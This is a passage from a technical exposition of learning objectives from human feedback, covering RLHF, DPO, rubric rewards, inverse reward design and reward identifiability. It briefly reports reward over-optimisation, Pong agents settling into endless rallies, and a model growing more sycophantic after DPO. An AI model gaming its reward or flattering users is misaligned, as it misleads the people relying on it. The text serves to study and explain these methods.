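The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. In the second term, π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, and the KL-divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the responses the policy writes. The divergence is zero if the policy hasn't changed and grows as the policy favours responses that the starting model would rarely have written. The penalty weight λ sets how much is subtracted from the objective for each unit of divergence.

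Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it prevents the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. Staying close to that text limits over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising after the responses stop improving. Because text consists of separate tokens, developers can't adjust the policy by differentiating the score directly, so they use reinforcement learning. For a long time, the standard algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which changes the policy in small, bounded steps.

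The best policy for this objective has an exact formula:

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose A, B and C are the only possible responses, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the starting model mostly writes the worst of them:

| Response | Score | Starting model | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10% | 34% | 66% | over 99.9% |
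| B | 1 | 30% | 38% | 27% | under 0.1% |
| C | 0 | 60% | 28% | 7% | under 0.1% |

When λ is 1, the policy writes B most often, even though raters prefer A, because the starting model wrote B three times as often as A. When λ is 0.1, the policy almost always writes A. The trained model's behaviour therefore depends on the starting model and the developer's choice of λ, as well as on the raters' preferences.

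How far the policy drifts also depends on how consistent the raters were. Only the ratio r/λ appears in the formula, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving λ. Consistent raters produce larger gaps between scores than inconsistent raters with the same preferences, so a policy trained on their choices will drift further at the same λ.

### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

In the 2017 system from Christiano and colleagues, the agent trained to maximise the reward predicted by the current reward network while raters compared clips of its recent behaviour. Meanwhile, the researchers kept refitting the network to all the answers so far. They also removed clues such as an episode ending when the robot falls over, so the agent had only the raters' answers to guide it.

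On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons per task worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Atari games took 5,500 human comparisons, and the results were more mixed. The agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. The researchers also tested a simulated rater that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. On most of the robotics tasks, human answers ranged from half as useful as the simulated ones to equally useful. They were more useful on one task, apparently because the instructions asked raters to favour a robot that stood upright. Each result with human raters comes from a single run, so small differences between tasks mean little.

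Collecting all the comparisons at the beginning worked badly. As the agent improved, it moved on to behaviour that was not covered by the comparisons used to train the reward network. In Pong, some agents trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent trains.

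They chose comparisons over numerical ratings because people gave more consistent answers that way. To test whether the form of the data itself mattered, they also trained reward networks on the exact total reward of each clip. Comparisons worked much better than these exact scores on the robotics tasks, probably because the scale of the rewards varied so much. On Atari, neither worked consistently better.

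Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) established the method for chat assistants in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They applied all four steps to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors using a screening test. They used roughly 13,000 prompts for the initial fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning prompts needed no human labels.

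For each reward-model prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine responses, which gave 6 to 36 pairs. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in one pass through the data. They fixed this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into a single training update. The reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, partly because training a larger one could be unstable.

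Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They also preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT models made up information in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3. Tests of social bias showed no significant improvement. Reinforcement learning also made the model worse on some public benchmarks, but the researchers greatly reduced this decline by mixing pretraining text into the updates.

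To check whether InstructGPT had learned only the tastes of the people grading it, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of labellers who had produced none of the training data. This group preferred InstructGPT's outputs at about the same rate as the original labellers. The researchers also trained reward models on comparisons from four fifths of the original labellers and tested them on the rest. Accuracy fell only from 72.4% on the labellers used for training to 69.6% on the others.

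For comparison, two labellers agreed 72.6% of the time, so the reward model predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller's choice would have. A perfect predictor could do better, since the other labeller also makes mistakes.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for the best policy can be run in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

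r(x, y) = λ log[π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + λ log Z(x)

So a policy that is optimal for some reward also reveals that reward, except for the term with Z(x). That term is hopeless to compute, because it sums over every possible response. But it is the same for all responses to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so it cancels:

P(y_w beats y_l | x) = σ( λ log[π\*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − λ log[π\*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

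We can check this against the table above. At λ = 1, the probability of A rises from 10% to about 34.3%, a factor of 3.43, and that of B rises from 30% to about 37.9%, a factor of 1.26. The first factor is about 2.72 times the second, and the natural logarithm of 2.72 is about 1, which is the gap between the scores of A and B.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces π\* with the policy being trained and minimises the log loss of this probability over the raters' choices. Each comparison raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. Comparisons that the policy currently gets wrong count for more, and when Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate. They also proved that DPO loses no generality, because adding a constant for each prompt can put any reward function in the form λ log(π / π_ref).

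What the developer gains is mostly simplicity. There is no reward model to train and no need to sample from the policy during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also credits the method with more stable training. In the original experiments it did at least as well as PPO:

- **Film reviews.** A classifier supplied the true reward for writing positive reviews. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of drift, ahead even of a PPO run that had access to the true reward.
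- **Summaries of forum posts.** GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. Human judges preferred DPO to PPO 58% of the time.
- **News articles.** The same summarisers, moved to a kind of text they hadn't trained on, beat the reference summaries 36% of the time with DPO and 26% with PPO.

The fourth experiment, on dialogue, provides less evidence about PPO. The PPO model the researchers obtained did no better than an untuned one, so they instead compared DPO with a method that samples 128 responses and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. DPO matched or beat this method. None of the models had more than 6 billion parameters.

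A drawback of DPO is that it gives the developer no separate reward model. A reward model can score whatever the policy writes next, including answers to prompts that nobody has labelled, such as the 31,000 in the InstructGPT study. Developers can also use it to pick the best of many samples or to train a different policy later. Standard DPO instead learns from a fixed set of pairs, which another model may have written. Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO generalises to unfamiliar inputs compared with an explicit reward model, and how over-optimisation shows up in it.

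The penalty can also fail to keep the policy close to the starting model. Often only one rater judges a pair, so the pair looks unanimous in the data. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' scores widens, and under DPO that gap widens only when the policy's probabilities move further from the starting model's. Unless something else limits this, the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the other without bound, whatever the value of λ. Reward models also tend to exaggerate the gap, but the developer applies the penalty after training them, to the finite scores they have reached.

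The derivation above treats a response as a single action. A robot takes many actions in a row, and the probability of one of them reflects everything that might follow. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, worked out the sequential counterpart using the Q-function, which gives the total reward expected from taking an action and then following the policy. If the policy is held fixed, the reward for a step is

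r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)]

V(s′) is the value of the next state and γ the discount factor. Hejna and Sadigh put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model in place of the reward, fit Q directly to people's comparisons of clips, improve the policy, and repeat. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which of two equally long clips is better, but it does change Q, so they also penalise large implied rewards to select one Q.

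On robotics benchmarks with human comparisons, the method was competitive with much larger reward models and varied less from run to run. When each episode has only one step, it reduces to DPO. In a workshop version, Hejna and Sadigh also penalise drift from the policy that collected the data, which serves as π_ref. Both methods still assume that people compare total rewards. Other models of choice use regret instead, which is how far the behaviour fell short of the best available.

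### What developers use now

People still compare outputs for the newest models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, published in June 2026, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' jobs. Anthropic describes the goal of this stage of training as behaviour that matches the values in Claude's constitution, its written account of how the model should act. So the raters' choices are one of several inputs used to reach that goal.

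Most developers who collect preference data reduce it to pairwise comparisons, according to Lambert's 2026 lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*. Raters may answer on a graded scale, which had eight points for early Claude models, but developers usually keep only which response won for training. Lambert puts a typical data contract at about $500,000, with much of the early work thrown away. Very few open models come with both their human preference data and the method of collecting it. In the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert nonetheless calls preference data hard to replace, because nobody can write a precise formula for what people want from a model's outputs.

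Much of today's preference data involves no human choice. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open language model, treats DPO more as a way to improve reasoning than to capture human values. The model's developers pair each response with a deliberately worse one because they believe the difference between the two matters more than the quality of either. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in 125,000 of the model's DPO pairs, the "preferred" response comes from a model with 32 billion parameters and the "rejected" one from a model with 0.6 billion. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs, and 10,000 more cover multi-turn conversations.

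In the first group, the size of the model that wrote a response is used in place of a judgment of the response itself. This can teach a model unintended behavior. After the DPO stage, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often as before. Training on the AI-judged pairs alone led to less sycophancy than training on the strong-and-weak pairs alone.

For some tasks, developers don't need comparisons. If a program can check a mathematical answer, for example, the result of the check can be the reward. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as the RLHF objective with a deterministic check in place of the reward model. A correct answer receives a positive reward and any other answer receives zero.

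Many tasks have no checkable answer, and for these developers increasingly write rubrics. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, define a rubric as a set of criteria c₁, …, c_K for a prompt, and give the usual reward as

r(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ × s(cₖ, x, y)

Here s is the response's score on one criterion, typically from an AI judge, and wₖ is that criterion's weight. A constitution is more general and applies the same principles to every prompt. Shan and Shao's examples of this approach include Constitutional AI and OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment.

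*Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) gives an end-to-end example of training with rubrics. A large language model wrote questions about roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents, with a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria for each question. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, answered without access to the document. A smaller judge model, given both the document and the rubric, scored each criterion and divided the total by the maximum possible score.

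During training, the policy wrote 32 answers to each question, and no person rated any of them. The training algorithm compared each answer's score with the average of the other 31 and made above-average answers more probable. The objective included the usual drift penalty, with λ = 0.01. The trained model earned 71.7% of the available reward on new questions and improved on four reasoning benchmarks unrelated to the documents.

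A rubric is easier to read than a reward network, but the policy still receives only one number. If three criteria are worth 3, 2 and 1 points, an answer that meets only the first gets the same score as an answer that meets only the other two. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) object to this in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, and use a method from educational testing that estimates a student's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers instead of adding up points. With a 4-billion-parameter model, their version scored 1.7 points higher than the standard algorithm across four sets of tasks.

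Human comparisons can also be used earlier, to decide what belongs in the rubric. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics and rewards it when a rubric scores the response people preferred above the one they rejected. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses human preferences to train a rubric writer for long research reports. Agents trained on its rubrics did better than agents trained on general rubrics written by people or on rubrics written by GPT-5.

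The judge also needs training. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several frontier models score each response on every criterion, and a smaller judge learns to reproduce their median score, so its standard of correctness is agreement with other AI systems.

### Judging one response with one score

In the InstructGPT study, each episode consisted of one prompt and one response. Bhattarai and colleagues also trained on single answers, and conversations of several turns make up about 4% of Olmo 3's preference pairs. When an episode ends after one response, a response that helps later, such as a clarifying question, gets credit only if the rater or judge anticipates the benefit. Shan and Shao list newer methods that score individual steps of reasoning or stages of an agent's task.

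The pipeline also usually keeps a single fitted score without recording its uncertainty. If A beats B in 7 of 10 comparisons, the best-fitting gap between their scores is 0.85, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 2.2, so B could well be the better response. If A wins 700 of 1,000 comparisons, the best-fitting gap is still 0.85, but the interval narrows to about 0.71 to 0.98. A reward model that reproduces the best fit gives the policy the same 0.85 gap in both cases, so the policy shifts towards A by the same amount.

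Christiano and colleagues used disagreement among their reward networks as a rough measure of uncertainty. They asked raters about the clips on which the networks disagreed most, though on some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random. The disagreement affected only which clips they asked about, since the agent still maximised the average of the networks' reward estimates.

Most rubric methods also use a single estimate. Shan and Shao describe a constitution as a prior over possible criteria and a rubric as a sample from the posterior for a particular prompt, but they note that most prompt-specific methods produce one rubric with no measure of uncertainty. Even a full posterior over criteria would differ from the one in inverse reward design. It would be updated on the prompt, whereas inverse reward design updates on the reward function a person chose to write, which is evidence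 of what that person wants.

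## Are the two approaches the same inference, and what should a person be asked?

A rater who prefers one response to another and a designer who writes a reward function are both making a choice, and a machine can work out which objectives would have made that choice likely. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, used this idea to develop a general method for interpreting almost any kind of feedback. The method needs a choice set and a grounding function ψ, which maps each option in the set to a robot trajectory or a probability distribution over trajectories. The grounding function is necessary because a reward function scores trajectories, while feedback such as pushing the robot or pressing its off switch is not itself a trajectory.

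The person is then assumed to be Boltzmann-rational:

P(c | r) = exp(β E[r(ξ)]) / Σ_c′ exp(β E[r(ξ′)])

Here c is the option the person picked and ξ is a trajectory drawn from ψ(c). The sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set, with ξ′ drawn from ψ(c′).

| Feedback | Choice set | Grounding | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show, ξ₁ and ξ₂ | Each trajectory stands for itself | exp(β r(ξ₁)) / [exp(β r(ξ₁)) + exp(β r(ξ₂))] |
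| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | Each trajectory stands for itself | exp(β r(ξ_d)) / Σ_ξ exp(β r(ξ)) |
| Correction | Every push q the person could have given | The robot's path, bent by the push: ξ_q | exp(β r(ξ_q)) / Σ_q′ exp(β r(ξ_q′)) |
| Switching off | Switch off, or do nothing | Off: the path so far, then standing still (ξ_off). Nothing: the robot's full path (ξ_R) | exp(β r(ξ_off)) / [exp(β r(ξ_off)) + exp(β r(ξ_R))] |
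| Proxy reward | Every proxy the designer could have written | The robot's behaviour in the training world under that proxy | exp(β E_r̃[r(ξ)]) / Σ_r̃′ exp(β E_r̃′[r(ξ)]) |

The comparison row is the Bradley–Terry model, and the proxy row is the likelihood from inverse reward design (IRD), with E_r̃ averaging over the robot's behaviour under proxy r̃. The correction row describes someone pushing a robot arm as it moves. The push displaces one point on the path, and the grounding bends the rest smoothly to fit, keeping both ends in place.

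Jeon and colleagues also apply the recipe to less obvious evidence. Suppose a robot could reach its goal over a carpet or along a paved path. If the carpet is spotless, people have probably been avoiding it. Or suppose someone tells the robot, "Do not go into the water." Standing still would obey the instruction, but the robot can infer that the person probably wants something else, because they could have just told it to stand still.

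### The lava example with a second piece of evidence

In the earlier lava example, the robot can take four steps across a lava square or six steps around it, and each step lowers the reward by 1. Suppose the prior probability that lava lowers it by another 10 is 0.1. Alice's written reward doesn't change that probability, because her training world had no lava.

Now suppose someone shows her both routes on a map with lava, and she picks the detour. The detour is better by 8 if lava costs 10 and worse by 2 if lava is harmless. With β = 1,

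P(detour | lava costs 10) = 1 / (1 + e⁻⁸) ≈ 0.9997

P(detour | lava is harmless) = 1 / (1 + e²) ≈ 0.12

P(lava costs 10 | detour) ≈ (0.1 × 0.9997) / (0.1 × 0.9997 + 0.9 × 0.12) ≈ 0.48

That is above the 0.2 threshold for a robot that maximises expected reward, so one answer is enough to change its route. But she can only give that answer if someone thinks to show her a route through lava.

We got the same 0.48 earlier, when Alice chose between two proxies in a training world with these two routes. The form of the feedback made no difference because both choice sets grounded to the same pair of trajectories. In this sense, IRD and preference-based learning are the same inference. They differed in the original example because no proxy could have led the robot to lava in a world without lava, while one of the routes in the comparison crossed it.

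Switching the robot off can be stronger evidence than a comparison. Suppose the robot has ten steps before time runs out, and Alice switches it off just before it enters the lava. It then stands still until the end, for a score of −10. Carrying on would have scored −4 if lava is harmless and −14 if it isn't. The same calculation raises the probability that lava takes 10 points off the score to 0.98. Alice gave up the target by stopping the robot, which would have been a 6-point mistake if lava were harmless.

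That figure applies only if her only alternative was to do nothing. If she could also have pushed the robot onto the detour, the fact that she didn't is also evidence. Jeon and colleagues call this "meta-choice". They tested it on a grid with lava, where a simulated person could either correct the robot or switch it off. A robot that took the unused option into account learned more from the same feedback. But when the simulated person picked the type of feedback at random, a robot that assumed the choice was deliberate had high regret.

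Jeon and colleagues combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their likelihoods, as Ratner and colleagues did with several proxies. In one case study, a robot arm had to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and a table. A proxy that worked in two training environments left many rewards possible, and some of them brought the arm too close to the person in new environments. Adding one improved trajectory and one comparison left only rewards that produced the right path in all four environments.

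### What the shared formula leaves open

The same formula applies to every row of the table, but the practical demands differ greatly, starting with who picks the options. In a comparison, a developer or an algorithm picks them and the person sees them all. In a demonstration, the person searches through far more possibilities than anyone could list, so the inference has to rely on an assumption about what they were, and a wrong assumption distorts the result.

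A large choice set is also hard to compute with. In *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) note that summing over all possible behaviours is rarely feasible when the reward is a neural network. A single choice also can't express a ranking or an example of what not to do. Their method treats a good demonstration as better than the agent's current behaviour and a bad one as worse, so every sum covers only observed trajectories. With small amounts of simulated feedback, the method beat the usual practice of fitting a reward to demonstrations and then fine-tuning it on comparisons.

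Answers also differ in how much information they can carry. A comparison has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit. Identifying one reward among a million candidates therefore takes at least 20 comparisons, even if the person never errs and every pair is chosen ideally. A demonstration can carry much more, because the person picks it from a much larger set.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, measured this on a small grid by working out which rewards remained possible after error-free feedback. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations ruled out the most rewards and stops ruled out the fewest. With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out the most, and they proved that this holds generally under mild conditions. A perfect demonstration identifies the best route but not how the worse routes rank,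 while comparisons can rank any two routes.

People also need different amounts of foresight in each role. A designer has to anticipate every hazard missing from the training world. A rater only has to judge the trajectories shown, although whoever chose the trajectories had to think of lava. Someone with an off switch doesn't have to anticipate anything, but they have to be watching, and they can respond only once the robot is already heading for the lava.

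Bayes' rule gives a full distribution from either kind of evidence, so the developer decides whether the machine stays uncertain. In the lava example, the more probable hypothesis after Alice picks the detour is still that lava is harmless, at 52%. A robot that kept only that hypothesis would cross the lava, while one that kept the whole distribution would go around.

### Active inverse reward design

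If a designer's choice is informative only relative to the alternatives, the machine can choose the alternatives. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) breaks reward design into a series of questions. Each question offers a small set of reward functions, and Alice picks the one that produces the behaviour she likes best in the training world. The machine updates its beliefs by IRD and then chooses the next set. The method combines the reward functions of IRD with the short, explicit choice sets of preference-based learning.

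The machine looks for the menu Q with the highest expected information gain:

Gain(Q) = H(answer | Q, D) − E_r[H(answer | Q, r)]

D stands for the earlier menus and answers, and H is entropy, which measures unpredictability. The expectation averages over the machine's current beliefs about the true objective r. The first term is large when the machine can't predict the answer. The second subtracts the part of that unpredictability that comes from Alice's own errors. If two options are equally good under every hypothesis about r, her answer is a coin flip, which has one bit of entropy, but the machine learns nothing about r from it.

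In the lava example, a 10% probability amounts to 0.47 bits of uncertainty. Asking Alice to compare the two routes would reduce this by 0.26 bits on average, while asking her to compare two lava-free routes would not reduce it.

Mindermann and colleagues explain the benefit using the example of an assistant that books flights. Alice wants cheap flights, but she would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She first penalises only price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a stop. When she adds a penalty for stops, it picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she considers the job done. She hasn't penalised overnight flights, because the assistant has never wrongly picked one, so it books one on her next trip.

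IRD can't fix this, because it learns from her final reward only that the $7 flight was the best available. Active IRD instead offers her two rewards that both ignore stops. One would lead the assistant to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither flight, but she picks the reward that leads to the daytime one, so the assistant learns that avoiding an overnight flight is worth more to her than the $2 difference.

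A small menu works because it can leave out the best option. If Alice always sees every proxy and never errs, she gives the same answer each time. With five proxies that lead to different behaviour, there are only five possible answers. Menus of two can reveal her full ranking of the five, which is one of 120 possible orders.

With a small menu, the machine also no longer has to guess which proxies Alice could have written, as it does in ordinary IRD, and the normalising sum covers only the proxies on the menu. Mindermann and colleagues draw each menu from a pool of 100 proxies and solve the planning problem for every proxy in advance, so the machine does no planning between questions. There are about 75 million ways to choose five proxies from 100, so the algorithm builds the menu one proxy at a time, each time adding the one that raises the expected gain most. This worked as well as a search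 through 10,000 random menus.

Mindermann and colleagues ran the experiments with simulated users whose β was 0.5. The two tasks were to choose among 100 flights with 20 features each and to move around a 10 × 10 grid, approaching some objects and avoiding others. The machine asked 20 questions in one training environment, and the researchers then measured regret in 100 new environments.

- **Menu size.** With randomly chosen menus and 10,000 candidate objectives, large menus did better on the first question. After about five questions, small menus had lower regret than full IRD, even though the researchers repeated full IRD 20 times.
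- **Choice of menu.** With a million candidate objectives and menus of five, choosing menus by information gain substantially outperformed both random menus and full IRD.
- **Setting weights.** In another version, Alice sets the weights of one to three features herself while the machine fixes the rest. This worked well even with one feature at a time.
- **Complex objectives.** The machine could learn an objective with hundreds of interactions between features although every reward on the menus was linear, because it learns only from the behaviour each reward produces.

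The simulated users followed the same formula, with the same β, that the machine used to interpret their answers. They also answered large menus as accurately as small ones, an assumption the researchers call unrealistic. So the results show that the questions are informative if the model of the user is right, but they don't show how well real designers would answer them.

Active IRD still can't learn about lava in a lava-free world, because every reward on every menu leads to lava-free behaviour there, so no menu is expected to provide information about lava. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the machine chooses the environment instead. It looks for one with high expected information gain, and the designer writes a reward that works there. A map with both the lava route and the detour would have positive expected gain, so the machine could find it without anyone suggesting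 it, provided that lava is among its features and the maps it searches include some with lava.

They tested the method on a simulated car merging into another lane. With simulated designers, it led to lower regret than picking environments at random or picking the most crowded ones. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, such as a nearly empty road where the current reward led to a crash. Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution then wrote rewards over four rounds. When the machine chose the environments by information gain, the resulting cars broke the fewest rules, such as those against collisions and leaving the track.

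### Corrections as comparisons

A person who corrects a robot chooses the comparison without being asked. One option is what the robot was about to do, and the other is what the person made it do instead. The corrected behaviour only has to be better than the plan it replaced, not the best available. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) extends the idea to people who rearrange the scene instead of moving the robot.

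Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, also use the timing of people's interventions. Their data are 876 corrections that 120 people made to a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. Each correction gives comparisons between the new path and the old plan. It also gives comparisons between moments before the person intervened, on the assumption that the robot's behaviour was getting steadily worse.

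Comparisons with the old plan were particularly good for inferring where the person wanted the object to go, and the earlier comparisons were particularly good for predicting when the person would step in. A model using both did well on both tests, including for people it hadn't trained on. Wang and Fitzgerald didn't use the learned values to control a robot, so we don't know whether using them would reduce the need for corrections.

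Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested corrections on a working robot arm in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*. The operator wears a headset that shows the next 1.5 seconds of planned motion and takes over if the plan looks wrong. While the operator is in control, the policy keeps proposing plans, and the system pairs each rejected plan with the motion the robot carried out from the same position. Training then favours the executed motion over the rejected plan, much as direct preference optimisation favours the preferred response over the rejected one.

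The researchers compared this with simply imitating the corrections. They also tried a mixed set of corrections, in which three of the five episodes came from operators who had no preview and reacted to what the robot did. The table gives success rates over 25 attempts:

| Training method | Corrections | Banana | Towel | Carrot | Lemon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Previewed | 56% | 40% | 28% | 36% | 40% |
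| Preference | Previewed | 56% | 68% | 52% | 40% | 54% |
| Imitation | Mixed | 60% | 52% | 36% | 60% | 52% |
| Preference | Mixed | 16% | 20% | 0% | 12% | 12% |

Preference training on the previewed corrections clearly helped with the towel and the carrot. But imitation did almost as well on average when trained on the mixed set, where preference training did far worse. Preference training averaged 31% on reactive corrections alone, so including them doesn't by itself explain the drop. With 25 attempts per figure, small differences could be chance, but a drop from 54% to 12% is too large to be chance.

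### When a question is worth its cost

Information is only worth gathering if it could change what the machine does. In the lava example, a robot that doesn't ask crosses the lava, for an expected score of −5. If it first asks Alice to compare the routes, there is a 21% chance that she picks the detour, in which case the robot takes it. Otherwise it crosses, now almost certain that lava is harmless. Its expected score rises to about −4.4. The question is worth nearly 0.6 of a step on a single trip, and nearly 600 steps if the robot will make the trip a thousand times.

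If the initial probability were 1% instead of 10%, Alice's choosing the detour would raise it only to 8%. The robot would cross regardless of her answer, so a single comparison would be worth nothing despite its positive information gain. It would be worth asking only if the robot could ask again, since two answers favoring the detour would raise the probability to about 41%.

Demonstrations are usually the best way to start, if the person can perform the task. Jeon and colleagues tested an algorithm on simulated grids that chose between demonstrations and comparisons by picking whichever would rule out more objectives. Demonstrations were best early on, when the machine knew little, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. Using both gave lower regret than demonstrations alone and took fewer questions than comparisons alone. The simulated person never made a mistake, so these results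 make both kinds of feedback look better than they would with real people.

Further demonstrations help less if the person keeps neglecting the same thing. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup upright but carry it past a laptop at varying distances, and the robot can't tell whether they don't care about the laptop or weren't paying attention to it. The robot in Merker, Walker and Bobu's *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, then names those features when it asks for more demonstrations.

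In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, people gave demonstrations that slightly improved the learned reward (by 0.021 on a normalised scale) when the robot named the neglected feature. Asking for more demonstrations without guidance made the reward slightly worse (−0.018), as did letting people watch the robot's current behaviour first (−0.016). The robot always named the right feature, so a system that sometimes named the wrong one would probably gain less.

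Comparisons are easy to give, but they are a poor use of time unless the pairs are chosen carefully. Larian and colleagues tested several kinds of feedback on grids with lava. When they picked questions at random, stops led to better rewards than comparisons did. Two random routes rarely differ in whether they touch lava, while stops tended to come just before the robot entered it. When an algorithm that knew the true objective picked the environments and questions, every kind of feedback brought regret close to zero. That took an average of 12 environments with stops and 5.5 with demonstrations.

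Written rewards suit a designer who can name the relevant features and see the behaviour each reward produces. Choosing from a menu is easier than writing a reward from scratch, but preparing the menus requires a planning run for every proxy in the pool, so the method is practical only where planning takes little compute.

Stops and corrections take little extra effort when someone is already supervising the robot. In the grid world used in *MAVRL* (2026), stops identified unsafe areas well but gave little information about where to go instead. Ratings reliably identified the goal but gave little information about the squares around it. A reward model trained on demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops together closely recovered the original reward.

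## How much of an objective can the evidence determine?

Combining different kinds of feedback helps because each kind leaves some objectives indistinguishable. Alice's trips around the original grid, for instance, were consistent with any weight on lava. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) partitions reward functions into groups, with two in the same group when no amount of a given kind of feedback could distinguish them. At best, that feedback shows which group contains the true objective.

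Whether that is enough depends on what the reward is for. Let f(R) be the evidence that reward R would produce, and g(R) the answer we need from it, such as the best policy on a particular map. The evidence is sufficient if, for any two rewards,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) ⟹ g(R₁) = g(R₂)

The machine doesn't need to identify which reward in the group is the true one, as long as they all lead to the same best behavior. Alice's grid has no lava, so the lava weight doesn't affect the best route there, but it can on a map with lava.

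### Changes that evidence can miss

Skalse and colleagues describe each group by the changes that keep a reward function in it. The simplest is positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number. If a robot chooses between two rooms worth 1 and 3, changing the values to 10 and 30 doesn't affect which room it should choose.

Masking lets the rewards vary freely on some transitions, where a transition is a state, an action and the state that follows. If a robot can move between a hall and a kitchen but can never get into the cellar, the reward for entering the cellar could be 0 or −1,000.

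Potential shaping moves reward from one step to another. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced it in 1999. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is zero where the episode ends, and changes the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a robot can go from the start to the end directly or by way of a middle state. The discount factor γ is 0.9, the middle has a potential of 10 and the other two states have a potential of 0:

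| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 0 | 9 |
| Middle to end | 10 | 0 |
| Start to end | 8 | 8 |

The route through the middle is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the original reward and 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 under the shaped reward. The direct route is worth 8 under both. Giving the start a potential of 3 would lower both routes' shaped totals by 3 and leave the choice unchanged.

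Redistribution over successor states applies when an action has several possible results. Suppose Alice's robot steps onto ice and is equally likely to reach the far bank or slide into a pond. One reward function gives 4 for the bank and 0 for the pond, and another gives the reverse. Stepping onto the ice is worth 2 on average under both. If staying put is worth 1, Alice would send the robot onto the ice in either case, so we couldn't tell from her decision whether she wants it on the bank or in the pond.

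### What each kind of evidence leaves open

The theorems below assume unlimited data and a person who chooses exactly according to the model, with a known β. If β is unknown, evidence from Boltzmann-rational choices also can't determine the reward's positive scale. A fragment is any stretch of a trajectory. A transition is impossible if the dynamics never produce it, and unreachable if the robot can't get to it from any starting state.

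| Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Every reward that makes the same actions best |
| Boltzmann-rational behaviour | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards of impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state; rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least positive scaling and rewards of impossible transitions; in some environments, any change that keeps the rewards in order and leaves zero at zero |
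| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least positive scaling, plus everything that noisy comparisons of whole trajectories leave open |

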